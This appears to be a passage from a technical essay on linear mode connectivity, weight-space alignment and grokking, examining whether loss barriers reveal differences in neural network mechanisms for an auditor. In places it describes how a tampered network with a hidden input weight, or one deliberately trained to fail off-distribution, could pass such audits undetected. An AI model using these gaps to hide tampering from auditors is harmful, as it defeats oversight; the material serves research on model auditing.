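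*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM* credits the paper with showing the converse, that linearly connected vision models use similar mechanisms, and bases its argument about fine-tuned language models on this claim.

A subtler version of this mistake concerns fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to change a network's mechanism because the network usually stays linearly connected to its starting point. Their experiments do show such failures, but Conjecture 1 doesn't imply them. The argument needs the converse, that linearly connected networks share a mechanism. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, makes the same mistake when it reports that a missing linear connection implies different mechanisms and takes this to suggest that simple fine-tuning may not remove spurious attributes.

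The experiments also don't test the two statements equally well. Lubana and colleagues built the cue-reliant and cue-free networks to differ and then found a barrier between them, which is evidence for the converse. Fine-tuning gives some evidence for the conjecture, since every barrier they describe came with a change in behaviour on the counterfactual test sets. But the similar pairs in that experiment were an easy case, because one network had started from the other and moved only a little, so a barrier was unlikely whether or not the conjecture is true.

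A harder test would be to train two networks separately from random weights so that both rely on the cue, align their neurons and check that the barrier between them disappears. The main image experiments don't include this test, because they pair a cue-reliant network with either a cue-free one or a fine-tuned copy of itself.

### Two connected solutions that use different inputs

The converse fails in the two-weight shape-and-background model from the first section. The model takes a shape input x1 and a background input x2, which are equal in all the training data, and its task is to output x1.

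As before, network A has weights (1, 0), network B has weights (0, 1), and the loss is zero along the whole line between them. The network a fraction a of the way from A to B outputs (1 − a)x1 + a·x2. With input (3, 3), the output is 3 for every value of a.

If only x2 changes, so that the input is (3, 5), the right answer is still 3. A outputs 3, the midpoint outputs 4, and B outputs 5. By the definition, A is invariant to interventions on x2 but not x1, and the reverse is true of B. The two models are therefore mechanistically dissimilar, even though they are linearly connected.

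The barrier formula gives 0 on the altered data, just as it does on the training data. The squared error at a is 4a², which is 0 at A, 1 at the midpoint and 4 at B. Between the two ends, the error stays below the straight line from 0 to 4, which passes through 2 at the midpoint. An auditor can tell the two networks apart by comparing their losses on the altered data, without interpolating between them.

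Models that differ as A and B do can be useful to combine. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) analyses a larger example of two models that have learned different features. Averaging their weights gives a model that uses the features of both, four of them genuinely related to the task and six spurious. In this example, the averaged model is as accurate as an ensemble that combines the two models' outputs. Someone merging models may therefore want two connected networks with different mechanisms, while an auditor would want to know about them.

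### The reply that the mechanisms must be equally complex

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this kind of example, noting that any two solutions of a linear system can be interpolated, whatever they rely on. They argue that a straight low-loss line can join different mechanisms only if the mechanisms are similarly complex. In the example above, reading x1 is exactly as hard as reading x2. Recognising a box is much easier than recognising a cat, so by their argument there should be a barrier between a network that recognises the box and one that recognises the cat.

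Lubana and colleagues prove a version of this for a small network with one hidden layer that sums its ReLU outputs with equal positive weights. They measure an attribute's complexity by the number of boundaries needed to separate the two labels. At complexity 0, a single threshold separates the labels. At complexity 4, the attribute's values fall into five bands with alternating labels, so the network has to learn four boundaries.

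The first step of the proof shows that two networks joined by a flat line must have the same units active on every input, after any reordering of the units. Along a straight line in weight space, the input to each hidden unit changes at a constant rate, and the network's output bends if a unit switches on or off partway. These bends cannot cancel, because a relu only bends upwards and every unit contributes positively to the output. The output can therefore stay constant only if no unit switches.

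The second half of the proof shows that networks relying on attributes of different complexity can't meet this condition. A unit that helps pick out one of several narrow bands is active on a different share of inputs than a unit that serves a single threshold. No reordering of the units makes them agree on every input, so the line between the networks has a barrier.

Conjecture 1 is that two networks separated by a barrier use different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues present the theorem as confirmation of this in a simplified setting, but they prove a restricted form of the converse, that networks using different mechanisms are separated by a barrier. They also argue that two networks with matching patterns of active units can be connected. This is a step towards the conjecture, but they don't prove that relying on the same attribute produces matching patterns.

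A small experiment fills part of the gap, using networks with 512 hidden units trained on 50,000 artificial examples. The examples contained a simple attribute of complexity 0 and a banded attribute of complexity 4. A network that could use both attributes relied on the simple one, and was linearly connected to a network that could use only the simple one. Neither was connected to a network trained on the banded attribute alone. Two networks trained separately on the banded attribute were connected after alignment. With this last result, the conjecture passes the harder test described earlier, though only in networks with a single hidden layer.

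Lubana and colleagues consider the case of two different, equally simple attributes possible in theory but not feasible in practice, because gradient descent tends to learn all the equally simple attributes at once. In the two-weight model, for example, gradient descent starting from (0, 0) on data where x1 = x2 raises both weights at the same rate and stops at (0.5, 0.5), without reaching A or B.

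However, training on other data can produce B. If x1 is noise and only x2 matches the label, training leads straight to (0, 1). Lubana and colleagues see little point in training on such data when the original data already teach both attributes. But someone who wants a model to depend on a particular input has an obvious reason to do so, so this part of the reply should not reassure an auditor much.

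### Pushing a network across a barrier

If a barrier means that the mechanism has changed, then forcing a barrier to appear might be a way of changing it. Lubana and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called connectivity-based fine-tuning. It starts from a cue-reliant network θC and needs two sets of labelled images, the original ones with cues and a small clean set known to have none. It adjusts a copy of the network, θ, to minimise

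total loss = L_clean + L_barrier + (1/K)·L_invariance,

where K is the number of classes.

L_clean is the ordinary classification loss on the clean images. It keeps the network good at the real task.

L_barrier pushes θ away from θC. At each step, the method picks a random point on the straight line between them, usually near the middle, and computes the loss there on images with cues. The term is the distance between that loss and 1:

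L_barrier = the average over t of |1 − L(images with cues; (1 − t)θ + tθC)|.

The method needs the target of 1 because the loss has no upper limit, so maximising it would never end. A loss of 1 is a moderate barrier, compared with about 2.3 for guessing evenly among ten classes.

L_invariance determines what the network changes to. For each class, the method averages the features in the network's second-to-last layer over images with cues and over clean images. The term sums the squared distances between these two averages across classes, so it penalizes the network if adding a box to pictures of cats shifts their average features. Because the term compares averages, the method doesn't require the same photograph with and without its box.

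Lubana and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate (0.01) and a small one (0.001). They also tried two methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features: retraining only the last layer, and retraining the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network. All the methods used the same 2,500 clean images. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three seeds, when 60% of the original training images had the box.

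| Method | Without cue | With cue | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer, then all layers | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

After ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate, the network still gave the answer indicated by the box 83.4% of the time when the photograph showed something else. After connectivity-based fine-tuning, it did so 8.75% of the time, which is about chance level. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by less than two points. A new network trained on only the 2,500 clean images reached 47.5% accuracy, so the method kept most of what the original network had learned about photographs.

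The results are weaker on CIFAR-100, where the network relied less on the cue but did not stop using it. With the cue in 60% of training images, the score with the image randomised fell from 85.3% to 14.6%, still above the 1% expected from guessing among a hundred classes. With the cue in 90% of training images, the score fell only from 57.9% to 46.0%.

The CIFAR-10 table also shows that accuracy alone would separate these networks, without measuring a barrier. On images with the cue, the network that had stopped relying on it scored 71.5%, while those that still relied on it scored up to 98.7%. This setting is therefore far from the auditor's problem, in which the two models have the same score.

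### What the barrier term does on its own

Lubana and colleagues also ran the method with one term removed at a time. Without the barrier term, the network kept using the cue. On CIFAR-100 with 60% cue data, it scored 81.6% with the image randomised, barely lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Matching the average features was not enough to stop the network using the cue on CIFAR-100, but it worked better on CIFAR-10, where the score was 24.4%.

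Without the invariance term, the networks relied on the cue much less, but on Dominoes the matching cue now lowered their accuracy. When 80% of the training data had cues, the network scored 71.3% on photographs alone and only 20.1% when the matching item of clothing was attached. The full method scored 70.8% and 69.7%. Lubana and colleagues explain that the network can satisfy the barrier term by avoiding the class that the clothing indicates. This raises the loss on images with cues, as the term requires, but the network's predictions still depend on the clothing.

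The figures only partly support this explanation. If the network were mainly avoiding the indicated class, it should do clearly better with randomly chosen clothing than with the matching item, yet it scored 22.2% with random clothing. It seems more likely that almost any picture of clothes lowered its accuracy. Even a network trained from scratch on clean photographs dropped from 48.5% to 31% when clothes appeared beside them. There may be some avoidance as well, since the first network scored 6.92% with the photograph randomised, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing.

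In either case, the barrier term moved the network to a different mechanism without selecting the intended one. This is good evidence that barriers and mechanisms are linked, because the researchers created the barrier and the behaviour changed as a result. But two networks can differ in many ways, and the height of a barrier doesn't distinguish between them. An auditor who found a barrier would still have to find out what had changed and whether the change was for the better.

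*AI Alignment* describes the method as a promising way to move models from spurious features to true ones. So far, the evidence comes from experiments where the spurious features were boxes and pictures of clothes that the experimenters added to the images.

### Knowing which attribute to vary

Every check on a mechanism in these experiments depends on a counterfactual dataset. Lubana and colleagues could make one because they had planted the cue and could move the box with a few lines of code. It is much harder to change the background of a real photograph without altering the lighting or the animal's outline. Lubana and colleagues suggest that future work could use image generators to produce such counterfactuals.

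Even with better tools, an auditor would still need to know what to vary. Connectivity-based fine-tuning also requires knowing the cue, because someone has to collect images without it. Measuring a barrier on ordinary data has the advantage of not requiring this knowledge, but if there is no barrier, the auditor still has to choose attributes to test.

Suppose the two-weight model has a third input, x3, which is 0 in all ordinary data. Network A now has weights (1, 0, 0), and a tampered network C has weights (1, 0, 7). Both output x1 on ordinary data, as does every network on the line between them. If an auditor suspects x2 and varies it, neither network's output changes, so the two are mechanistically similar under interventions on x1 and x2. But when x3 is 1, C's output is off by 7, which the auditor would discover only by varying x3.

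## Networks that compute the same thing yet are separated by barriers

If Conjecture 1 is right, alignment should be able to remove any barrier between two networks that share a mechanism. Separately trained networks that have all learned the same computation are a good test of this. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers on one problem in number theory, changing only the random seed. Here, "mechanism" means a network's internal computation, whereas the conjecture defines mechanisms by input attributes.

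The task is to classify an elliptic curve, an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, as rank 0 or rank 1. A rank 0 curve has finitely many solutions in fractions, while a rank 1 curve has infinitely many that come from one basic solution. The input is the curve's first 128 Frobenius traces. For a prime p, the trace is p + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo p, and the traces at other positions follow from those at primes.

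The networks averaged 98.7% accuracy on rank-0 curves and 99.5% on rank-1 curves. Konda interpolated between all 1,225 pairs without aligning them, and defined the barrier as 1 minus the lowest accuracy on the line between the two networks. The barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.556, which corresponds to 44% accuracy, slightly worse than chance. At a barrier of 0.89, the interpolated network classifies only 11% of the curves correctly, so it still separates the two ranks fairly well but swaps their labels.

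Yet any two of the 50 networks agreed on more than 98.8% of the test curves, and on average agreed on 99.2%. Konda concludes that they all compute effectively the same function, each with a few errors of its own. But high accuracy alone guarantees most of this agreement, because two networks that each get about 0.9% of the curves wrong can disagree on at most 1.8%. Pairs disagreed on 0.8% on average, so a typical pair shared slightly more than half of its errors.

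The internal evidence is more useful. In all 50 networks, the first layer's attention, which selects the positions to read from, was 2 to 50 times stronger at prime positions than at others. Konda worked out the circuit of one representative network in detail. Twenty of the layer's 512 neurons were enough to predict the rank. Three of the five most informative neurons weighted the primes almost exactly as in the Mestre-Nagao sum, a formula number theorists use to estimate rank. Coarser checks found the same broad structure in the other networks.

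This is good but incomplete evidence for a shared mechanism. The prime traces determine the others, so two networks could use partly different positions and still give the same output on every real curve.

The barriers don't refute Conjecture 1, because symmetries may account for them, as Konda expected. Separately trained networks normally have a high barrier between them before alignment. The height of that barrier was also uninformative here, since it varied from 0.18 to 0.89 while the disagreement between networks stayed between 0.5% and 1.2%. The relevant measure is how much alignment can lower the barrier.

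### How the matching methods work

Activation matching compares how neurons respond to data. For each layer, the method:

1. runs the same inputs through networks A and B and records how strongly each hidden unit responds to each input;
2. scores every possible pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B by how much their responses differ;
3. finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total difference, which a standard algorithm can do exactly;
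4. puts B's units in the matching order.

In the |x| example, this would find the swapped units at once.

Weight matching needs no data, but it has a circular problem to solve. A unit's incoming weights are listed in the order of the units one layer down, so two units are comparable only if the neighbouring layers are already in matching order. The method therefore:

1. starts with all of B's units in their existing order;
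2. picks one layer and scores every pairing of units by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are, given the current order of the neighbouring layers;
3. finds the best one-to-one pairing and reorders that layer of B;
4. moves to another layer, and keeps going until no reordering improves the match.

Each step finds the best order for a single layer, but the procedure can still get stuck on a poor set of orderings, because finding the best order for all the layers together is an NP-hard problem with no known fast solution.

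Sharma and colleagues found cases where weight matching failed even though they knew a good ordering existed. They aligned two VGG-16 networks at the end of training, then applied the same ordering to checkpoints saved during training. It reduced the error barrier to between 3% and 8% throughout, compared with about 70% for unaligned trained networks. When they ran weight matching on the earlier checkpoints, it didn't find a good ordering until about epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass over the training data). Weight matching also failed on pruned networks, from which they had removed most of the weights, but the ordering from the full networks worked. An auditor who had only the early checkpoints or the pruned networks would have reported a barrier that a known reordering removes.

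### Transformers can be rotated as well as reordered

Transformers have other symmetries besides reordering their neurons. A transformer carries information from layer to layer in a vector called the residual stream. Each layer rescales this vector to a standard length before reading it, then adds its results to the stream. Rotating the vector doesn't change its length, so if we rotate all the weights that read from it or write to it in the same way, the network computes exactly what it did before.

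For example, suppose the stream holds (3, 4) and a layer reads the first number using weights (1, 0). Rotating both by a quarter turn gives a stream of (−4, 3) and weights of (0, 1), so the layer still reads 3. Other angles mix the two numbers, and reordering them cannot undo this.

Attention adds further symmetries. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and their order doesn't matter. Within a head, two of the weight matrices affect the result only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix doesn't change the result if the other is adjusted to cancel it.

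Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, searched this larger set of symmetries. They trained six-layer vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and small GPT-2-style language models on text from books. Besides the two matching methods above, they used learned matching, which directly optimizes for low loss on the line. It starts from the weight-matching result. At each step it applies the current reorderings and rotation to B, which doesn't change B's outputs. It then blends B with A in roughly equal parts, computes the blend's training loss, and adjusts the reorderings and rotation slightly to lower that loss.

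The table gives the loss barriers on test data. In the row marked "reordering only", the residual stream could be reordered but not rotated.

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
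| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

A barrier of about 0.5 remained between the vision transformers however well the search ordered their units, but it disappeared when the search also allowed rotations. An auditor who only reordered units would have flagged every pair, even though the models in each pair differed only in their random seeds.

The outcome also depended on where the search started. When Theus and colleagues started learned matching from the weight-matching result, the barrier on CIFAR-10 reached zero within one or two epochs. A barrier remained after 15 epochs when they started from the same networks unaligned, with the same permitted symmetries. Learned matching made only a small correction to the weight-matching result. It left the reorderings almost unchanged and mostly turned the residual stream by less than 45 degrees in any direction, so an alignment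 can be nearly right and still leave a visible barrier.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, lowered the barriers further by transforming both networks instead of only B. They report near-zero barriers between language models with 160 million weights, and small barriers between models with billions of weights. For a large vision transformer, accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 69% along the whole line.

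In principle, transforming both networks has no advantage over transforming only one. All these symmetries act linearly on the weights, so undoing A's transformation along the whole line leaves every blend's outputs unchanged and only B transformed. A perfect one-sided search would therefore remove any barrier that the two-sided search removes. Transforming both networks helps because it makes the search easier.

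A search this powerful could also lead to the opposite error, connecting two networks that work differently. Learned matching looks for any transformation that lowers the loss on ordinary data, and Theus and colleagues tried it only on models trained for the same task. They did not test whether it would join a network that relies on a planted cue to one that doesn't. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives a reason to check. It studies a form of linear connectivity in which the two models' computations run almost independently inside the merged network, so they need not be alike.

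### Models made of experts

Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a gate decides how much each one contributes. The order of the experts can also differ between two runs. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, align such layers in two stages. They first pair each expert in one model with an expert in the other, by comparing either the gate's weights or a summary of each expert's weights that doesn't depend on the order of its neurons. They then use weight matching to align the neurons within each pair.

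Four experts have only 24 possible orders, so Tran and colleagues could check their method's choice against all of them. In 12-layer vision transformers, its choice ranked between second and fifth on average. The barrier it left was higher than the best order's by at most 3.4% of the reduction the best order achieved. A bad order could be almost as bad as no alignment. Trying every order soon becomes impractical as the number of experts grows, because 16 experts have about 21 trillion orders.

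However, Tran and colleagues inserted new expert layers into a transformer and trained only those layers. The two models in a pair shared all their other weights, which made them easier to connect. The low barriers don't show that separately trained mixture-of-experts models would connect as well.

### Barriers that depend on the optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in the weights. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, with the newer Muon. They trained GPT-2-type models of about 30 million weights on five text collections and aligned them by learned matching. A straight-line barrier of 0.18 to 0.45 remained after alignment between two models trained with the same optimiser. Letting the path bend once reduced the barrier to 0.01 to 0.06.

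The bent path does not support Conjecture 1, which concerns straight lines. These models differed only in their seeds and had already been aligned with the best method of 2025, so either the remaining barrier of 0.18 to 0.45 is a false alarm or the models differ in ways nobody has identified.

The two optimisers also produce weight matrices that differ in how strongly they stretch inputs in different directions. In the models that Zhang and colleagues examined, AdamW's matrices stretched inputs very strongly in a few directions, while Muon's stretched them more evenly. Reordering and rotation cannot change the amounts of stretching, so they can't turn one kind of matrix into the other. Zhang and colleagues still found a bent path from an AdamW model to a Muon model on which the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55.

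In very small networks, two solutions can have no low-loss path between them at all. Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset for a network with two hidden units where the solutions that AdamW and Muon tend to reach both fit the data perfectly. Every path between these solutions, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least 0.5. The two solutions divide the training examples differently between the hidden units, and they can give different answers on new inputs. Whether their mechanisms count as different depends on which changes to the input one tests.

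A barrier between a suspect model and a trusted one may therefore reflect the choice of optimiser. An auditor should use a trusted model trained with the same recipe as the suspect one, but the supplier may not disclose that recipe.

### Small gains near the ends of the line

The barrier measures only the worst point on the line between two networks. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) looked at the best points instead. They aligned 50 pairs of ResNet-20 networks, each 16 times the usual width and trained on CIFAR-10. Moving a tenth of the way from either network towards the other raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, but accuracy then fell as the midpoint approached. Without alignment, the same step lowered accuracy by 0.07 points. A step in a random direction made almost no difference.

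So the gain depends on moving towards another trained network whose neurons are in matching order, which suggests that alignment finds a real correspondence between the two. The gain might also serve as a check on whether an alignment has worked, but probably not for a single pair, because it averaged 18 out of 10,000 test images and varied between pairs by nearly as much. It was also negligible in networks of normal or double width, where a check would be most useful because large barriers remained after alignment.

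The gain doesn't come from copying B's answers either. When the blend corrected one of A's mistakes, its answer matched B's about 41 times in 60 and an unrelated third network's about 39 times in 60.

### Whether the conjecture can be refuted

Conjecture 1 is hard to refute because it concerns barriers that no symmetry can remove, while an auditor knows only that a particular search failed to remove one. If a search removes the barrier between two networks that share a mechanism, the pair fits the conjecture. If the search fails, a defender can reply that a better one would have succeeded. That reply is reasonable given results from the past few years. In the GPT-2-type models of Theus and colleagues, for example, rotation removed most of the barrier that remained after reordering.

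No one has a full list of the symmetries to search, either. Zhao and colleagues describe finding the complete set as an open problem for many architectures. Tran and colleagues proved that their list is complete for the gate of a mixture-of-experts layer, but only under certain conditions and without counting the symmetries inside each expert. They left out gates that select a single expert, because those have an additional symmetry.

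It is also unclear what should count as a symmetry. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, point out that some changes to the weights leave the outputs nearly unchanged on the data a network receives, but not on other inputs. For instance, if one pixel is always predictable from its neighbours, a neuron can take its input from the neighbours instead.

Counting such changes as symmetries would defeat the purpose of the conjecture. The shape-reading and background-reading networks of the two-weight model would count as equivalent, because they agree on all ordinary data. The conjecture therefore allows only architectural symmetries, which hold for every input. As a result, some barriers between networks that are equivalent in practice may count as differences in mechanism.

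This strict reading makes the conjecture testable, because researchers can build networks without the usual symmetries. One method fixes some of each neuron's weights at random constants, different for each neuron, so that no two neurons are interchangeable. Researchers can then measure the barrier between two such networks without searching for a reordering of their neurons. Bürgin and colleagues note that removing symmetries in this way does not always make separately trained networks linearly connected. If two of these networks had a barrier between them and responded alike to every counterfactual test set, they would be a counterexample to Conjecture 1.

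Another option is to use very small ordinary networks. A hidden layer of eight units has 40,320 orderings, so a computer can try them all, although the researcher would still have to deal with rescaling.

### What a fair test would need

For networks of practical size, a researcher can replace the claim that no symmetry removes the barrier with a falsifiable one, that a specified search with a specified amount of computation does not remove it. Before looking at the suspect pair, the researcher has to fix the amount of computation, which symmetries the search covers, where it starts and how many attempts it gets. Otherwise, they could stop early to keep a barrier or continue until it disappears. The search should also exclude methods that change what a network computes. Theus and colleagues tried one such method, which lets a neuron match a mixture of several others. It often improved the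 midpoint, but the aligned copy of B was no longer exactly equivalent to B.

The search must then be tested on control pairs. The simplest pair is a network and a copy of it with the neurons reordered and the residual stream randomly rotated. The two are equivalent by construction, so any barrier left after alignment is due to a failure of the search. This test is too easy to use alone, because every weight has an exact match. The early checkpoints and thinned networks of Sharma and colleagues are harder controls for which a good ordering is already known.

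The most relevant controls are separately trained networks with the same data, optimiser and size as the suspect pair, provided that counterfactual tests or a study of their circuits show that they work alike. They give the range of barriers to expect between networks that work the same way. On CIFAR-10, for example, a barrier of 0.36 after weight matching would be normal for the vision transformers of Theus and colleagues, but it would be far above the normal value of zero after learned matching with rotation. The test also needs pairs known to differ, such as a cue-reliant and a cue-free network, to check that the search doesn't remove the barriers it should reveal.

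Konda's 50 networks would suit such a test. They have only about 500,000 weights each, so even a compute-intensive search would be practical, and there is already evidence that they share a mechanism. If they do, Conjecture 1 predicts that some alignment removes all 1,225 barriers. If some barriers remained after a search that had passed its controls, a defender of the conjecture could still argue that those networks differ in a way Konda's checks missed. The researcher would therefore also have to define in advance what counts as the same mechanism, which is already difficult for networks that do modular addition by the same method but with different internal frequencies.

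## Grokking: models that memorise, models that generalise, and the path between them

Researchers know in unusual detail how small networks do modular addition, which makes these networks useful for deciding what counts as the same mechanism. In modular addition, the count starts again after a fixed number, so on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. A network learning this task can memorise its training examples early and start getting new examples right only after much further training, which researchers call grokking.

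Grokking raises two problems for an auditor who relies on connectivity. A network that has memorised and a network that can add both fit the training data, so measuring the barrier on that data might not reveal the difference. Two networks that add perfectly can also use different internal circuits, so a barrier between them might be a false alarm. In this section, a network's mechanism means its internal circuit, except where the section uses Lubana and colleagues' definition, which is based on input attributes.

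### How a small transformer adds

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for thousands of epochs, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

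The training included weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks did not grok.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds:

1. It places the number a on a circle at an angle of 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It does the same for b.
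2. It combines these values to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

On a 12-hour clock, frequency 1 makes each hour 30 degrees. The numbers 8 and 6 are then at 240 and 180 degrees, which add up to 420, or 60 after subtracting a full turn, the position of 2. At frequency 5, each hour is 150 degrees, so 8 is at 120 degrees and 6 is at 180. These add up to 300, the position of 2 at this frequency. Both frequencies give the right answer from different internal numbers.

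With a modulus of 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the next-best answer, which scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak together only at the right answer. Removing any one of them from the outputs raised the loss a lot. Removing everything except these five lowered the loss by 70%, which is strong evidence that the network adds in this way.

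### A circuit that grows before the test score changes

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to define two progress measures that track the circuit's growth during training. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its outputs, so it measures how well the circuit would perform alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network would perform without the circuit.

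| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle phase, the network comes to rely on the circuit even for examples it has already memorised. The test loss stays high because the memorised material still interferes with the circuit's output on new pairs. The test score jumps only in the last phase, when weight decay removes that material.

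Two checkpoints from the middle phase, say at epochs 2,000 and 9,000, are therefore a hard case for an auditor. Their training and test losses are about the same, but the later one contains a largely finished circuit for addition.

The progress measures reveal this difference only to someone who knows which frequencies the finished network will use. They also don't give early warning on every task. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted the measures to a network that learns whether two numbers are both odd or both even. The restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss, after a plateau of thousands of epochs.

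### Training as a low-loss path

A checkpoint from epoch 1,400 of such a run has memorised its examples, and one from epoch 14,000 can add. Both have low training loss. If the path may bend, the training run itself is a low-loss path between them, because it goes from one to the other in small steps and the training loss stays low on the way.

This can happen in a model with only two weights. Suppose the task is to average two numbers, but the two numbers are always equal in the training data. The model outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2, so it fits the training data perfectly whenever w1 + w2 = 1. Training might first arrive at the weights (2, −1). A very small weight decay then moves the model along the line w1 + w2 = 1 to the point nearest zero, (0.5, 0.5), while the training loss stays at zero. On the new input (3, 5), whose average is 4, the model's output changes from 1 at the start to 2.5 halfway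 and 4 at the end.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that a much broader class of models behaves like this. Training first quickly reaches the set of weights where the slope of the training loss is zero. Weight decay then slowly moves the model along that set while shrinking its weights, which improves generalisation if smaller weights suit the task.

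Their analysis covers regression, where the model predicts a number and can reach a loss of exactly zero. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network is a classifier, which can always lower its loss a little more by becoming more confident, so the zero-loss set in the theory lies infinitely far away in weight space. The theory therefore applies to this network only by analogy.

### Overlapping low-loss regions

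*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) describes the same drift in terms of two low-loss regions of weight space. A low-loss region is the set of all weights whose loss on a given dataset is below a chosen threshold. The training data define one region, and the validation data, which the network doesn't train on, define the other. A memorising network is only in the training region, while a network that has grokked is in both.

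Their network was a two-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 97, trained on a random half of the 9,409 pairs. Training accuracy reached 100% at around epoch 1,000. The training loss then fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002, with some spikes, by the time validation accuracy approached 99%. This network grokked without weight decay, although it used dropout, another form of regularisation. Tian and colleagues argue that the small remaining training loss was enough to keep the weights changing.

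They also searched for curved paths between independently trained networks, moving one layer at a time. In ten attempts, the loss on the full set of pairs stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85% along the path. They take this as evidence that all networks with low loss on the full set form one connected region. But the networks at both ends of every path could already add, so these paths do not join a memorising network to a grokked one.

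Tian and colleagues then found a way to prevent grokking. Since a + b = b + a, a network trained on 3 + 5 also learns something about 5 + 3. A random half of the pairs includes at least one ordering of about 75% of the distinct sums. They instead kept both orderings of each sum in the same half, so the training half covered only 50% of the distinct sums. They did not change the network, the training settings or the number of training examples. Across ten seeds, validation accuracy stayed low throughout training.

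Grokking returned when only 60% of the matching pairs were kept together, which covered 68% of the sums. It did not return at 70%, which covered 65%. With ordinary random splits, grokking appeared between 64% and 70% coverage. This agreement suggests a simpler explanation, that the network has to see enough distinct sums. The results are consistent with the account based on overlapping regions, but can be explained without it.

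Tian and colleagues could not measure the size of a region directly because the space has too many dimensions, so they instead trained networks to lower the training loss while raising the validation loss. On a small dataset for a harder task, raising one number to the power of another, these networks reached about 100% accuracy in training and almost 0% in validation. An auditor therefore can't rule out from low training loss alone that someone deliberately trained a network to fail on other data.

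### Separate basins and noisy training

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this picture, because it describes memorising and generalising solutions as competing basins. Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε decreases. A low λ means many nearly equivalent solutions lie nearby.

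They describe grokking as a move from a memorising basin with a high λ to a generalising basin with a low λ. They trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 53 and estimated λ from the training data alone. The average λ over 100 seeds rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed.

Their formulas support this ranking less than the measured curve does. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, the memorising formula gives a λ of at most 27,136, while the reference value for a generalising network that uses all of its units is 80,896. The generalising value is lower only if the network effectively uses fewer than 344 units. The two numbers are also not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, which lowers its value.

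Cullen and colleagues measured no paths or barriers, and their theory doesn't require a barrier between the two basins. For example, an invented loss of two weights, x²y⁴, is zero wherever x = 0 or y = 0, so the zero-loss points form a cross. Away from the centre, the loss grows as x² off the arm where x = 0, which gives λ = 1/2, and as y⁴ off the arm where y = 0, which gives λ = 1/4. Although the arms have different coefficients, a path through the centre joins them at zero loss. The straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) has a barrier of about 0.022. Memorising and generalising networks could be related in the same way, and a region that singular learning theory treats as a basin need not be a basin in the sense of Neyshabur and colleagues.

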